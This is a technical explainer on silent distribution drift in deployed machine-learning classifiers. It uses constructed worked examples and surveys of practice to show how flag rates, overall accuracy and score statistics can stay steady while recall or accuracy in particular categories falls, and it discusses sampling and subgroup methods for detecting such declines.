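# Silent distribution drift in deployed AI classifiers: how headline statistics stay normal while decisions get worse

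## How deployed classifiers are monitored and how their data change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into normal or abnormal. Engineers build most classifiers today by machine learning, fitting the program to a large set of past examples with known labels. These examples stay fixed while the world the classifier works in keeps changing. Distribution drift is a change over time in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them, compared with the data used to build the classifier. Drift often shows up in the statistics that operators monitor, and somebody fixes it. In silent drift, accuracy falls somewhere, perhaps for one disease or one hospital, while those statistics stay within their normal range.

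### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hypothetical content filter on a social platform gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, which its builders intend as the probability that the post breaks the platform's rules. The operators choose a threshold, say 0.8, and the filter flags every post that scores above it. Moderators then review the flagged posts.

Suppose 100,000 posts arrive in a day and 2,000 of them break the rules. Comparing the filter's decision on each post with whether it actually broke the rules gives four possible outcomes, and a table of their counts is called a confusion matrix.

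| | Breaks the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 (true positives) | 600 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 500 (false negatives, or misses) | 97,400 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags, here 1,500 of 2,000, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 1,500 of 2,100, or 71%. The flag rate is the share of all posts that the filter flags, here 2.1%, and computing it doesn't require knowing which posts break the rules. Overall accuracy is 98.9%, only slightly above the 98% that a filter would reach by never flagging anything.

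All of these measures depend on where the operators set the threshold, but AUC ("area under the curve") depends only on how the classifier ranks posts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rule-breaking post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC can therefore stay the same while the filter stops working. If a software fault halved every score, for example, AUC would not change, but no post could score above 0.5, so a filter with a threshold above 0.5 would flag nothing.

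Such a fault would destroy the classifier's calibration. A classifier is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about nine in ten posts that score about 0.9 should break the rules.

Accuracy, AUC and the flag rate are headline metrics, each of which summarizes the whole stream in one number. The alternative is to measure each category separately, where a category is any subset of cases with its own accuracy figure, such as threats, investment scams or posts in Portuguese.

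### What can change in the data

Write X for a post as the filter receives it and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of post and label, and it splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of posts and labels, P(X, Y), can be split into factors in two ways. One is the distribution of posts, P(X), times the probability that a particular post breaks the rules, P(Y|X). The other is the share of rule-breaking posts, P(Y), times the distribution of posts within each class, P(X|Y). Different kinds of drift change different factors.

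In an input-mix shift, which statisticians also call covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, the platform might open in Brazil, after which a fifth of its posts are in Portuguese. The rules have not changed, so any given post would have had the same correct label a year ago. The shift does no harm if the filter handles Portuguese as well as English, but if its training data contained little Portuguese, its errors will be concentrated in those posts.

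A base-rate shift, or label shift, changes P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose the police break up a spam ring and rule-breaking posts fall from 2,000 a day to 1,000, with the remaining ones looking just like the old ones. The filter still catches 75% of them, so recall is unchanged. But it also still wrongly flags about 606 harmless posts a day, against only 750 correct flags, so precision drops from 71% to 55%. AUC does not change, because it does not depend on the relative sizes of the two classes.

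A change in the base rate does harm calibration. Suppose an ambiguous kind of post is 49 times as frequent among rule-breaking posts as among harmless ones. When 2% of all posts break the rules, Bayes' rule gives odds of 49 × 2/98 = 1 that such a post breaks them, so a well-calibrated filter gives it a score of 0.5. If the base rate falls to 1%, the odds become 49 × 1/99 and the probability drops to about 33%, but the filter still gives a score of 0.5. A base-rate shift therefore changes P(Y|X) for ambiguous inputs even when people's interpretation of the rules stays the same.

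In a boundary shift, the correct label for the same kind of post changes because people have changed their minds or the meaning of the input has changed. For example, if the platform bans advertisements for vaping products, which it used to allow, every such advertisement goes from harmless to rule-breaking overnight. This kind of shift changes P(Y|X) directly and is usually called concept drift.

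A pure boundary shift is the worst case for an operator. If the posts do not change, the filter computes the same scores as before. The flag rate and every other statistic based only on inputs and scores therefore stay the same, so monitoring them cannot detect the shift.

Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. An election brings new topics (input mix), more abuse (base rate) and quite possibly an emergency rewrite of the rules (boundary). The kinds of shift can also be confused. When spammers start to write "cr3dit" for "credit", writers on computer security often call it concept drift, because the features that identify spam have changed. But if a moderator would have called the new wording spam a year earlier, the boundary has not moved and this is an input-mix shift. The distinction matters in practice because a boundary shift makes some old labels wrong and an input-mix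 shift does not.

Changes also differ in speed. The vaping ban is a sudden change, as is a software update that alters how the platform encodes images. An emoji that slowly picks up an abusive meaning is a gradual one. Some changes also recur, like the rush of shopping scams before Christmas. A sudden change produces a step in any statistic that responds to it, but an alarm that compares each week with the one before can miss a gradual change. If recall falls from 75% to 63% over a year, it drops about a quarter of a point per week. If moderators measure it each week on 400 posts known to break the rules, the estimate has a standard error of roughly two points, which hides the weekly decline. A comparison with the launch week would reveal the fall after about six months.

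The terms for drift are older than most of the systems they now describe. Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger used "concept drift" in the title of a 1986 paper on programs that learn a concept from a stream of examples while the concept itself changes. "Covariate shift" comes from statistics, where Hidetoshi Shimodaira used it in 2000 for the case in which only the inputs change. "Dataset shift" became the general term for any difference between the joint distribution in training and in use, partly through an MIT Press book with the term in its title, published at the end of the 2000s. Usage still varies, and many authors call all of these "concept drift".

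### What operators can see, and when

The operators of the content filter can immediately see the posts, the scores, the flag rate and the mean confidence, which is the average probability that the filter assigns to whichever class it scores higher. A dashboard can plot these every minute, and formal tests can compare today's posts or scores with a reference set. None of these quantities includes correct labels, so none measures accuracy. They can change while accuracy stays the same, as in the Brazilian launch if the filter copes well, and accuracy can fall without changing them.

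True labels arrive late. A moderator may reach a flagged post in an hour, an appeal may take weeks, and some scams come to light only when victims complain. In malware detection, the first label is sometimes wrong, and the verdict can take days to years to settle. Recall calculated from three-month-old labels measures how the filter performed three months ago.

Labels are also selective. Moderators on this platform review only the posts that the filter flags, so the other posts never get labels, however long the platform waits. The reviews supply the top row of the confusion matrix, 1,500 posts that broke the rules and 600 that did not, which is enough to calculate precision. Calculating recall also requires the number of misses, which are all among the 97,900 posts that nobody reviewed. If 500 of those posts break the rules, recall is 75%, but if 5,000 do, because some new kind of scam scores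 low, recall is 23%. The moderators would record the same 2,100 reviews and 71% precision in both cases, so reviewing more flagged posts, or reviewing them more accurately, will not distinguish between them.

Retraining on those records can make the problem worse, because the only new examples of abuse in them are ones the old version caught. User reports help a little, but people tend to report material that offends them, and a closed group of willing participants may never report anything.

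The dependable remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged posts, but this is tedious and expensive. With 500 misses in 97,900 posts, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five. The 95% interval for that count is about 1.6 to 11.7, which corresponds to between 160 and 1,140 misses that day and recall between 57% and 90%. An audit of that size would detect a drop in recall to 23%, but it could not distinguish a decent month from a mediocre one, especially within a single category.

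### How common monitoring is

The best recent figures come from American hospitals, which use classifiers to predict, for example, which inpatients will deteriorate. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey for the US health department. Among hospitals with predictive models in their electronic records, 79% had carried out "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" on at least some models, and 58% had done so for all or most. Another 18% did not know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Only 38% of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger systems.

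*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but covered a larger group of 1,752 hospitals, including some whose models ran outside the records system. Of these hospitals, 53% monitored most or all of their models after deployment. About a third did not check most of their models in any of the ways the questionnaire listed: for accuracy, for bias, or by monitoring after deployment.

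Roughly half the hospitals invited to the survey replied, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for that. The wording of the question is a bigger limitation. It does not distinguish a single check after launch from continuous monitoring, so a hospital that looks at one AUC a year could truthfully answer yes. It also does not cover which statistics the hospital watches or how it obtains labels.

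Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, recruited mostly through LinkedIn messages and a paid panel. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in production. Among all participants, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback. For both performance and drift, participants relied heavily on summary statistics with fixed alert thresholds. They complained that setting the thresholds was laborious and that false alarms caused fatigue. A team can reduce false alarms by widening the range it treats as normal, but this also hides more drift.

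Few participants complained about labels. Problems with data quality and availability, including missing true labels, made up only 8% of the difficulties they described, although one participant reported lacking balanced labels for all the subgroups they wanted to compare. Perhaps most of these teams get labels easily, but it is at least as likely that many of them monitor statistics that don't require labels. An older survey gives some support to the second explanation. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) asked 188 practitioners which aspects of their models they monitored. About 63% named inputs and outputs, and 13% named fairness, the only listed aspect that normally requires comparing groups.

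The same practitioners estimated that their organisations monitored about 39% of their production models. This is consistent with the 77% that Naveed and colleagues found, because a practitioner who monitors one model out of five counts as a "yes" in a survey of people, even though only 20% of that practitioner's models are monitored.

The trade press has also reported that 48% of organisations monitor production AI for accuracy, drift and misuse. This figure comes from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* and deserves less trust. The analysis covered 316 respondents, many of them readers of technology newsletters. Only 30% of the organisations had generative AI in production, so many of those not monitoring may have had little to monitor. The write-up also gives the monitoring rate for small companies as 9% in one place and 29% in another.

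Nobody seems to have surveyed how many organisations count errors by category or audit their unflagged cases, the two practices most likely to expose silent drift. Official guidance is also limited. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring deployed AI systems, and reported repeated calls for more guidance.

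## How an average stays level while accuracy falls

Different sets of decisions can produce the same headline metric. Accuracy can fall while that metric stays level because easier cases have become more common, false alarms have replaced correct flags, the classes have become harder to tell apart, or the correct labels have changed. The worked examples in this section are invented, with figures that make the arithmetic easy to check. Some rely on changes that cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence in a real data stream, but approximate cancellation is enough to keep a metric inside the range its operators treat as normal.

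### When easier cases become more common

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If category k makes up a share wₖ of all inputs, and the classifier is right on a share aₖ of that category, then overall accuracy is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

In a constructed example, a company receives 10,000 customer emails a month in three languages, and a classifier sorts them into urgent and not urgent.

| Language | Share, before | Accuracy, before | Errors, before | Share, after | Accuracy, after | Errors, after |
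|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 96% | 280 | 80% | 96% | 320 |
| Spanish | 25% | 90% | 250 | 16% | 90% | 160 |
| Portuguese | 5% | 88% | 60 | 4% | 72.5% | 110 |
| All | 100% | 94.1% | 590 | 100% | 94.1% | 590 |

Accuracy on Portuguese emails fell by 15.5 points, and errors on them nearly doubled even though fewer arrived. But the company also received fewer Spanish emails, which the classifier often gets wrong, so errors on those fell by 90. The extra English emails added 40 errors, and the total was 590 in both months.

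To separate the two effects, calculate what overall accuracy would have been with the new mix of languages and the old accuracy in each: 0.80 × 96 + 0.16 × 90 + 0.04 × 88 = 94.72%. The new mix alone would have raised accuracy by 0.62 points. The deterioration in Portuguese took the same amount away, since 4% of 15.5 is 0.62. In general, with a prime marking the later period,

A′ − A = Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ) aₖ + Σ w′ₖ (a′ₖ − aₖ)

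where the first sum is the mix part of the change and the second is the accuracy part. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a split of this kind in 1955 for comparing rates in two populations, such as the death rates of two countries when one has older inhabitants. Economists have a close relative in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) discusses alongside newer methods for classifiers.

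The formula above weights the change in mix by the old accuracies, but this choice is arbitrary. With the new accuracies, the two parts would be +0.775 and −0.775 points, which makes little difference here. In other cases the choice reverses the diagnosis. Suppose a classifier has two categories of equal size, with accuracies of 95% and 85%. The accuracies then swap, and the first category grows to 80% of the stream, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. With the old accuracies as weights, the mix part is +3 points and the accuracy part is −6, so an operator would look for a fault in the classifier. With the new accuracies, the mix part is −3 and the accuracy part is zero, so the operator would blame the mix. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) studies such reversals in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and finds that small samples,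 badly specified models and contrived parameters do not fully account for them. It is safer to calculate the split both ways and to look at the category accuracies themselves.

A new category has no old accuracy to put into the formula. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing old and new data only where they overlap. They train a second classifier to guess from the inputs alone whether an example is old or new, and give the most weight to examples it cannot place confidently. The weighted examples form a shared population. The change in error then splits into three steps: the inputs shift from the old mix to the shared one, the relation between inputs and labels changes within the shared population, and the inputs shift from the shared mix to the new one.

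Cai and colleagues' motivating case is a model that predicts whether people are employed. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and for 61% in Maryland. If accuracy fell because groups that were already hard to predict are more common in Maryland, the builders can give those groups more weight in the existing training data. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, the builders may have to collect new labels. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two mix steps is somewhat arbitrary, so the method still leaves the problem of choosing a reference. It also requires some labels from the new population.

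Even when the mix of categories stays the same, the overall average can hide a decline in a small category. Had the proportions of languages stayed the same, the fall in Portuguese would have lowered the company's overall accuracy by 0.775 points, to about 93.3%. If staff check a random 1,000 emails a month, their estimate of overall accuracy has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so they would probably attribute the drop to chance. Such uneven deterioration seems to be normal. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) say in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that performance loss after deployment is rarely uniform, with some subgroups losing a great deal while others may not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for changes in the distribution of correct and incorrect predictions as well as in the average,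 because performance can change in one region of the data while the overall figure remains stable.

### When false alarms replace correct flags

Many operators watch the flag rate because, unlike counting errors by category, it doesn't require labels. The flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, so a drop in one can offset a rise in the other. In this constructed example, a filter receives 10,000 items in each of two months, and 500 break the rules each month.

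| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 450 | 350 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless items flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flag rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 82% | 64% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.5% | 96.5% |

Misses triple and false alarms double, but the filter flags 550 items in both months. Overall accuracy falls by only two points because 95% of the items are harmless and the filter still passes nearly all of them.

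If π is the share of items that break the rules, R is recall and q is the share of harmless items that the filter flags by mistake (the false-positive rate), then

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)q

When the share of violations, π, is 5%, a 20-point drop in recall lowers the flag rate by one point. Harmless items outnumber violations by 19 to 1, so the false-positive rate, q, has to rise by only about one point to offset this, from 1.05% to 2.1%. The rarer the violations, the smaller the rise in q needed to offset a given loss of recall.

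dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, give the same formula in a paper on quantification, the task of estimating how many members of a class a data set contains without necessarily identifying them. Their illustration has 1,500 items, 1,000 of them positive. A classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly flags 170 negatives, so it counts exactly 1,000 positives while being right on only 77% of the items. For somebody who wants to know how many mosquitoes of one species live in an area, this is a perfect result. For somebody who has to act on each item it is poor, and the count is the same either way. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces the bias of such counts to the difference between false positives and false negatives. In the filter example that difference is 50 before the change (100 − 50) and 50 after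 it (200 − 150), which is why the number of flags doesn't move.

Quantification researchers have a standard correction for the bias. They solve the formula above for π, using values of R and q measured on old labelled data:

π = (flag rate − q) / (R − q)

With the filter's original values, this gives (0.055 − 0.0105) / (0.90 − 0.0105), or 5%, in both months. The estimate is correct both times, but in the second month only by luck, because R and q have both changed. It gives the operators no reason to suspect either change.

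In this example, reviewers who check flagged items would notice the problem because the share that are violations drops from 82% to 64%. A rise in the base rate can remove even that warning. Suppose violations double to 1,000 and the filter catches 455 of them, perhaps because most of the new ones are of an unfamiliar kind. If it flags harmless items at the original rate, it makes about 95 false alarms and again flags 550 items. Precision is now 83%, slightly higher than at the start. Recall has fallen from 90% to 45.5%, but only an audit of unflagged items would reveal this.

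### When the classes become harder to tell apart

Operators who don't trust the flag rate alone often also track the mean and spread of the scores, but these can stay constant too. In a constructed example, half of the inputs are positive and half negative, and the classifier flags every input that scores above 0. Scores within each class are normally distributed. At first the class means are +2 and −2, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Later the means are +1 and −1, and each class has a standard deviation of 2.

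Two equal classes with centres at +m and −m, each with standard deviation s, have an overall mean of 0 and an overall variance of m² + s². If m falls from 2 to 1 while s rises from 1 to 2, the variance stays at 5 (4 + 1 at first, 1 + 4 later), and the flag rate stays at 50% by symmetry. The error rate is the probability that a score falls on the wrong side of zero, which depends on m/s. That ratio drops from 2 to 0.5, so the error rate rises from 2.3% to 30.9%.

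The mean distance of scores from the threshold is also a weak indicator of error, although an operator might track it expecting a failing classifier to produce more borderline scores. It falls only from 2.02 to 1.79 as the error rate rises to 31%. If the centres drifted all the way to zero with the variance still at 5, the classifier would be guessing, with an error rate of 50%, and the mean distance would be 1.78. The distance changes so little because the scores that have spread outwards, many of them on the wrong side of the threshold, offset the ones that have moved in.

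Mean confidence is little better at revealing the loss of accuracy. Suppose the builders converted scores into probabilities when the classes were far apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score x is positive were then e⁴ˣ, so a score of 1 meant a probability of 98%. After the change the correct odds are eˣᐟ², and an input with a score of 1 is positive only 62% of the time, but the classifier still assigns it 98%. Over the whole stream, mean confidence falls from 97.7% to 94.0% while accuracy falls from 97.7% to 69.1%.

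Mean confidence matches accuracy only if the classifier is well calibrated on the new data, and an operator can't assume that it is after the data have changed. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved that a perfect solution to any one of three problems would also solve the other two: calibrating a classifier on shifted data, estimating the share of each class in those data, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on them. An operator who uses average confidence to estimate accuracy therefore still has to calibrate the classifier on the new data, which is an equally hard problem.

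Some data pipelines rescale every batch of inputs or scores to a fixed mean and variance, which automatically moves the centres together by just enough to balance the wider spread. If the centres stay at +2 and −2 while noise raises the standard deviation from 1 to 4, the raw variance climbs from 5 to 20, which would be hard to overlook. Rescaling the batch to a variance of 5 halves every score, putting the centres at +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 2. A dashboard placed after that step would show no change in the mean or variance.

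The distribution changes shape as two separate humps merge into one, so a full comparison of old and new scores would reveal the drift. A measure of class overlap, such as the share of scores close to the threshold, would also change. Reducing the distribution to a few summary figures hides the drift.

Even an elaborate monitor can have this weakness. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) examined one that checks how typical each new label is given its input and accumulates evidence of a change when the results stop looking like the old ones. He simulated pairs of numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, using the first number as the input and the second as the label. When the averages moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the evidence of a change became extremely large. When they moved instead to (20, 10), so far that the old and new data formed two separate clouds, the monitor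 detected no change, because it measured only the relation between input and label, and that relation had stayed the same. Predictions remained valid, so the miss was harmless. In the example of the two classes, the miss is harmful because accuracy falls while the monitored statistics stay the same.

### When the labels change and the inputs do not

An operator with better statistics could have found the drift in the overlap example without labels, but could not find a pure boundary shift that way. The filter flags 550 of 10,000 items and catches 450 of the 500 violations. Suppose its owners ban something they used to allow, so that 300 previously harmless items now count as violations, and the filter flags none of them. It now catches 450 of 800 violations, so recall falls from 90% to 56%, and accuracy falls from 98.5% to 95.5%. The flag rate stays at 5.5% and precision at 82%, because the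 newly banned items are all among the unflagged ones, which nobody reviews.

A monitor without labels cannot detect a change that leaves the input distribution, P(X), the same. The classifier is a fixed function, so any statistic calculated from inputs and scores depends only on the inputs, and its distribution stays the same too. An alarm that goes off by chance once in 20 weeks will continue to do so at that rate. More data or a more sensitive test would not help, because the distribution of the inputs has not changed.

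In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans made through the American lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. He fitted a simple credit-scoring model to the 2008 loans and monitored the later loans with four label-free monitors, which covered the scores, the input features and two measures of the model's certainty. He then artificially reversed the recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted, for a growing share of loans, up to 25%. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before. If 25% of outcomes were reversed at random, a model that had been right on 80% of loans would drop to 65%. The readings could not have changed, because the monitors do not use labels, and Solozobov presents the result as a check that his software did not leak labels into them, not as a discovery.

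His other comparison is more informative about practice, because boundary shifts often come with changes in the inputs. After a ban on vaping advertisements, for instance, sellers may reword them. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that label-free drift detectors depend on the two kinds of change happening together, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise says they can find only drift that alters the inputs. Solozobov added random noise to borrowers' income and other features in two versions of the data, one with the true outcomes and one with up to 20% of them reversed. The monitors reacted to the noise, but their readings were identical in the two versions. Such an alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not how many labels changed with them. In the unaltered Lending Club data, ordinary changes among borrowers pushed all four monitors past their thresholds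 from 2012 onwards, so an operator would have had an alarm every year whether or not the boundary had shifted.

Solozobov suggests monitoring disagreement among several models to address the blind spot. This can help when the inputs have changed in a way that simpler statistics miss, but it cannot detect a pure boundary shift, because disagreement among fixed models depends only on the inputs, whose distribution has not changed. If one of the models is retrained on recent labels, disagreement can respond to the shift, but the monitor then depends on labels.

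An alternative to detecting drift is to estimate the new accuracy directly from old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that for an arbitrary classifier this is possible only under assumptions that leave a single candidate for the new relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). They illustrate the difficulty with two normal distributions, but a constructed example with whole messages is easier to follow.

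A spam filter flags every message that contains a link. In an old sample of 1,000 messages, 450 of the 500 spam messages and 150 of the 500 harmless ones had links. The filter missed 50 spam messages and wrongly flagged 150 harmless ones, an error rate of 20%. This month only 420 of 1,000 messages have links, and there are no labels. If this is an input-mix shift, a message with a link is still harmless 25% of the time and a message without one is still spam 12.5% of the time. The filter would then be expected to make 177.5 errors, or about 18%. If it is a base-rate shift, 90% of spam and 30% of harmless messages still have links, so spam must have fallen to 200 messages. The filter would then miss 20 spam messages and wrongly flag 240 harmless ones, an error rate of 26%. The unlabelled messages are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the filter has improved slightly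 or become considerably worse.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), a theoretical paper, gives a similar example of choosing between two features. No amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data is enough to determine which feature to rely on, because the two possible situations differ only in how the new data are labelled.

These proofs show that no method works for every kind of drift, but a method can still work for many kinds, and Garg and colleagues propose one in the same paper. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy on the new data. In tests on image and text data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also state that the method must fail on some drifts. It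 fails, for instance, in the previous example of overlapping classes, where it would predict an error rate of about 7% when the true rate is 31%.

Even with labels, a boundary shift may not show up in overall accuracy. If a rule change makes 50 missed violations acceptable and bans 50 items that the filter had correctly passed, it removes 50 errors and adds 50 new ones. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the connection between a model's error and this kind of drift "rather vague" for such reasons.

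### Which numbers move

The table gives the figures from the four constructed examples, along with the labels an operator would need in order to notice each change.

| What changes | Level in the example | Moves in the example | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases become more common while one category deteriorates | Overall accuracy (94.1%) | Accuracy in Portuguese (88% to 72.5%); shares of each language | Labels in each category |
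| False alarms replace correct flags | Flag rate (5.5%) | Recall (90% to 70%); precision (82% to 64%); overall accuracy (98.5% to 96.5%) | Labels for flagged items |
| Classes overlap more | Mean and variance of scores; flag rate (50%) | Overall accuracy (97.7% to 69.1%); mean confidence (97.7% to 94.0%), though far too little | None, if the monitor compares whole distributions |
| Correct labels change while inputs do not | Every statistic of inputs and scores, including flag rate and mean confidence; precision (82%) | Recall (90% to 56%); overall accuracy (98.5% to 95.5%) | Labels for unflagged items |

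AUC would have fallen from 0.998 to 0.760 as the overlap grew. But AUC requires labels from both classes, so it becomes available as late as overall accuracy does. It also does not measure calibration, which matters a good deal for hospital risk scores.

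## Measuring accuracy category by category

To find a decline hidden by a steady average, an operator has to label a sample of cases and count the errors in each category separately. The counting is easy, but it is harder to get enough labelled cases in a rare category and to decide which of fifty noisy error rates to believe.

### Recall and precision from a sample

Suppose moderators label a random sample of a platform's posts, both flagged and unflagged. They find 40 threats, of which the filter had flagged 34 as threats, so estimated recall for threats is 85%. The filter flagged 50 posts in the sample as threats, so estimated precision is 34 out of 50, or 68%. Precision for threats can only be calculated if the filter gives a reason for each flag, but precision for posts in Portuguese can be calculated without reasons, because wrongly flagged posts can also be sorted by language.

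Forty threats is a small number. A standard confidence interval for a proportion p estimated from n cases is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 71% to 93% for recall and from 54% to 79% for precision. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down near 100%. If the filter had caught all 40 threats, it would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

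To compare two periods, the operator needs enough positives in each to tell a real fall from chance. The usual approximation is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ = 1.96 sets a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and z₂ = 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power). For a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 196 labelled positives per period. A fall from 90% to 85% would take about 683. If the operator knows the original recall almost exactly, from a large labelled set collected at launch, about 86 positives per period are enough for the ten-point fall.

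These are counts of positives, and most posts are harmless. If investment scams make up 0.2% of traffic, moderators have to label about 98,000 random posts to find 196 scams.

### Labelling fewer posts

In a constructed example, a platform receives a million posts a month, 2,000 of them investment scams, and its classifier catches 90% of the scams. In stratified sampling, the operator groups the posts by classifier score and labels a larger share of posts in the groups where the scores suggest scams are more likely.

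| Score | Posts | Scams | Posts labelled | Weight | Scams found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 (flagged) | 4,000 | 1,800 | 500 | 8 | 225 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20,000 | 190 | 4,000 | 5 | 38 |
| Below 0.2 | 976,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 122 | 0.08 |

Pooling the labelled scams would give a recall of 225/263, or 86%, which is wrong because the moderators checked a larger share of some groups than of others. Inverse-probability weights correct this. Each flagged post had a one in eight chance of selection, so each scam found among them counts as eight. The weighted scam counts for the three groups are 1,800, 190 and 10, so estimated recall is 1,800/2,000, or 90%.

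With 12,500 labels, the standard error is about 2.1 points, which would take 98,000 labels to match with random sampling. The reduction in labels is the same after recall falls to 80%, provided that the extra misses also score mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. But the estimate moves in larger jumps than a reader would expect from its standard error. In most months the moderators find no scams scoring below 0.2. When they do find one, it adds 122 scams to the estimated total and lowers estimated recall from about 90% to 85%.

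Sampling the lowest group takes 8,000 labels and usually finds nothing, but skipping it can hide a drop in recall. Suppose 400 scams of a new kind arrive and all score about 0.05. True recall drops to 75%, but if the lowest group is skipped, the estimate stays at 90%, because weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of being selected. With that group included, the moderators would find three or four of the new scams on average, enough to bring the estimate down to about the right level.

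### Watching fifty categories at once

An operator who tests 50 categories a month at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms each month even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, so each of the 50 categories is tested at 0.05/50, or 0.1%. The chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%. But with 196 positives per period, the power to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in a given category drops from 80% to 31%. Restoring 80% power would take about 427 positives per category.

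Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm, which helps when several categories fail together. When only one has failed, the two thresholds are close.

Another option is to test all 50 categories at 5%, then label fresh samples from both periods for the few that raise an alarm and retest those categories at 2%. The probability of two independent false alarms for a category is 0.1%, the same as under Bonferroni, but the power is about 55%. This only works if the platform has kept enough old posts to draw a second baseline sample.

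### Searching for the categories that fail

The operator may not know which categories to test. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, a program that checks combinations of recorded attributes, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. During training, it lists every combination that covers at least a chosen share of the data, 1% in the paper's main data sets. After deployment, it counts right and wrong predictions for each combination in a reference window and in the current one. It then divides each change in accuracy by its estimated standard error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any combination.

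A threshold as high as 5 is reasonable because the program makes so many comparisons. The Adult data set, which has 48,842 census records with 14 attributes, yields 192,099 combinations. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would put the threshold at about 5.15. Giobergia and colleagues chose 5 by experiment.

The researchers tested DriftInspector by corrupting the data for one randomly chosen subgroup at a time. In the Adult dataset, where the classifier predicts a person's income bracket, they reversed the subgroup's labels to create an artificial boundary shift. In CelebA, a set of about 206,000 annotated photographs of celebrities, they blurred the subgroup's images. They compared DriftInspector with detectors that track overall accuracy, including DDM and ADWIN, two standard methods explained below.

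| Share of drifts missed | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.8% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 12.1% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 24.3% |

DriftInspector raised false alarms in 1.6% of the undamaged Adult runs and in none of the CelebA runs. It outperformed the other methods when the damaged subgroup was small. Once that subgroup made up a tenth of the data or more, all of these methods detected the drift almost every time.

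The program is less precise at identifying which subgroup has failed. In one CelebA run, Giobergia and colleagues blurred the photographs that had four particular attributes, which made up 7.5% of the test images. The program ranked this subgroup 17th. Many of the subgroups ranked above it were narrower versions of it, so a person reading the list would still have found the problem.

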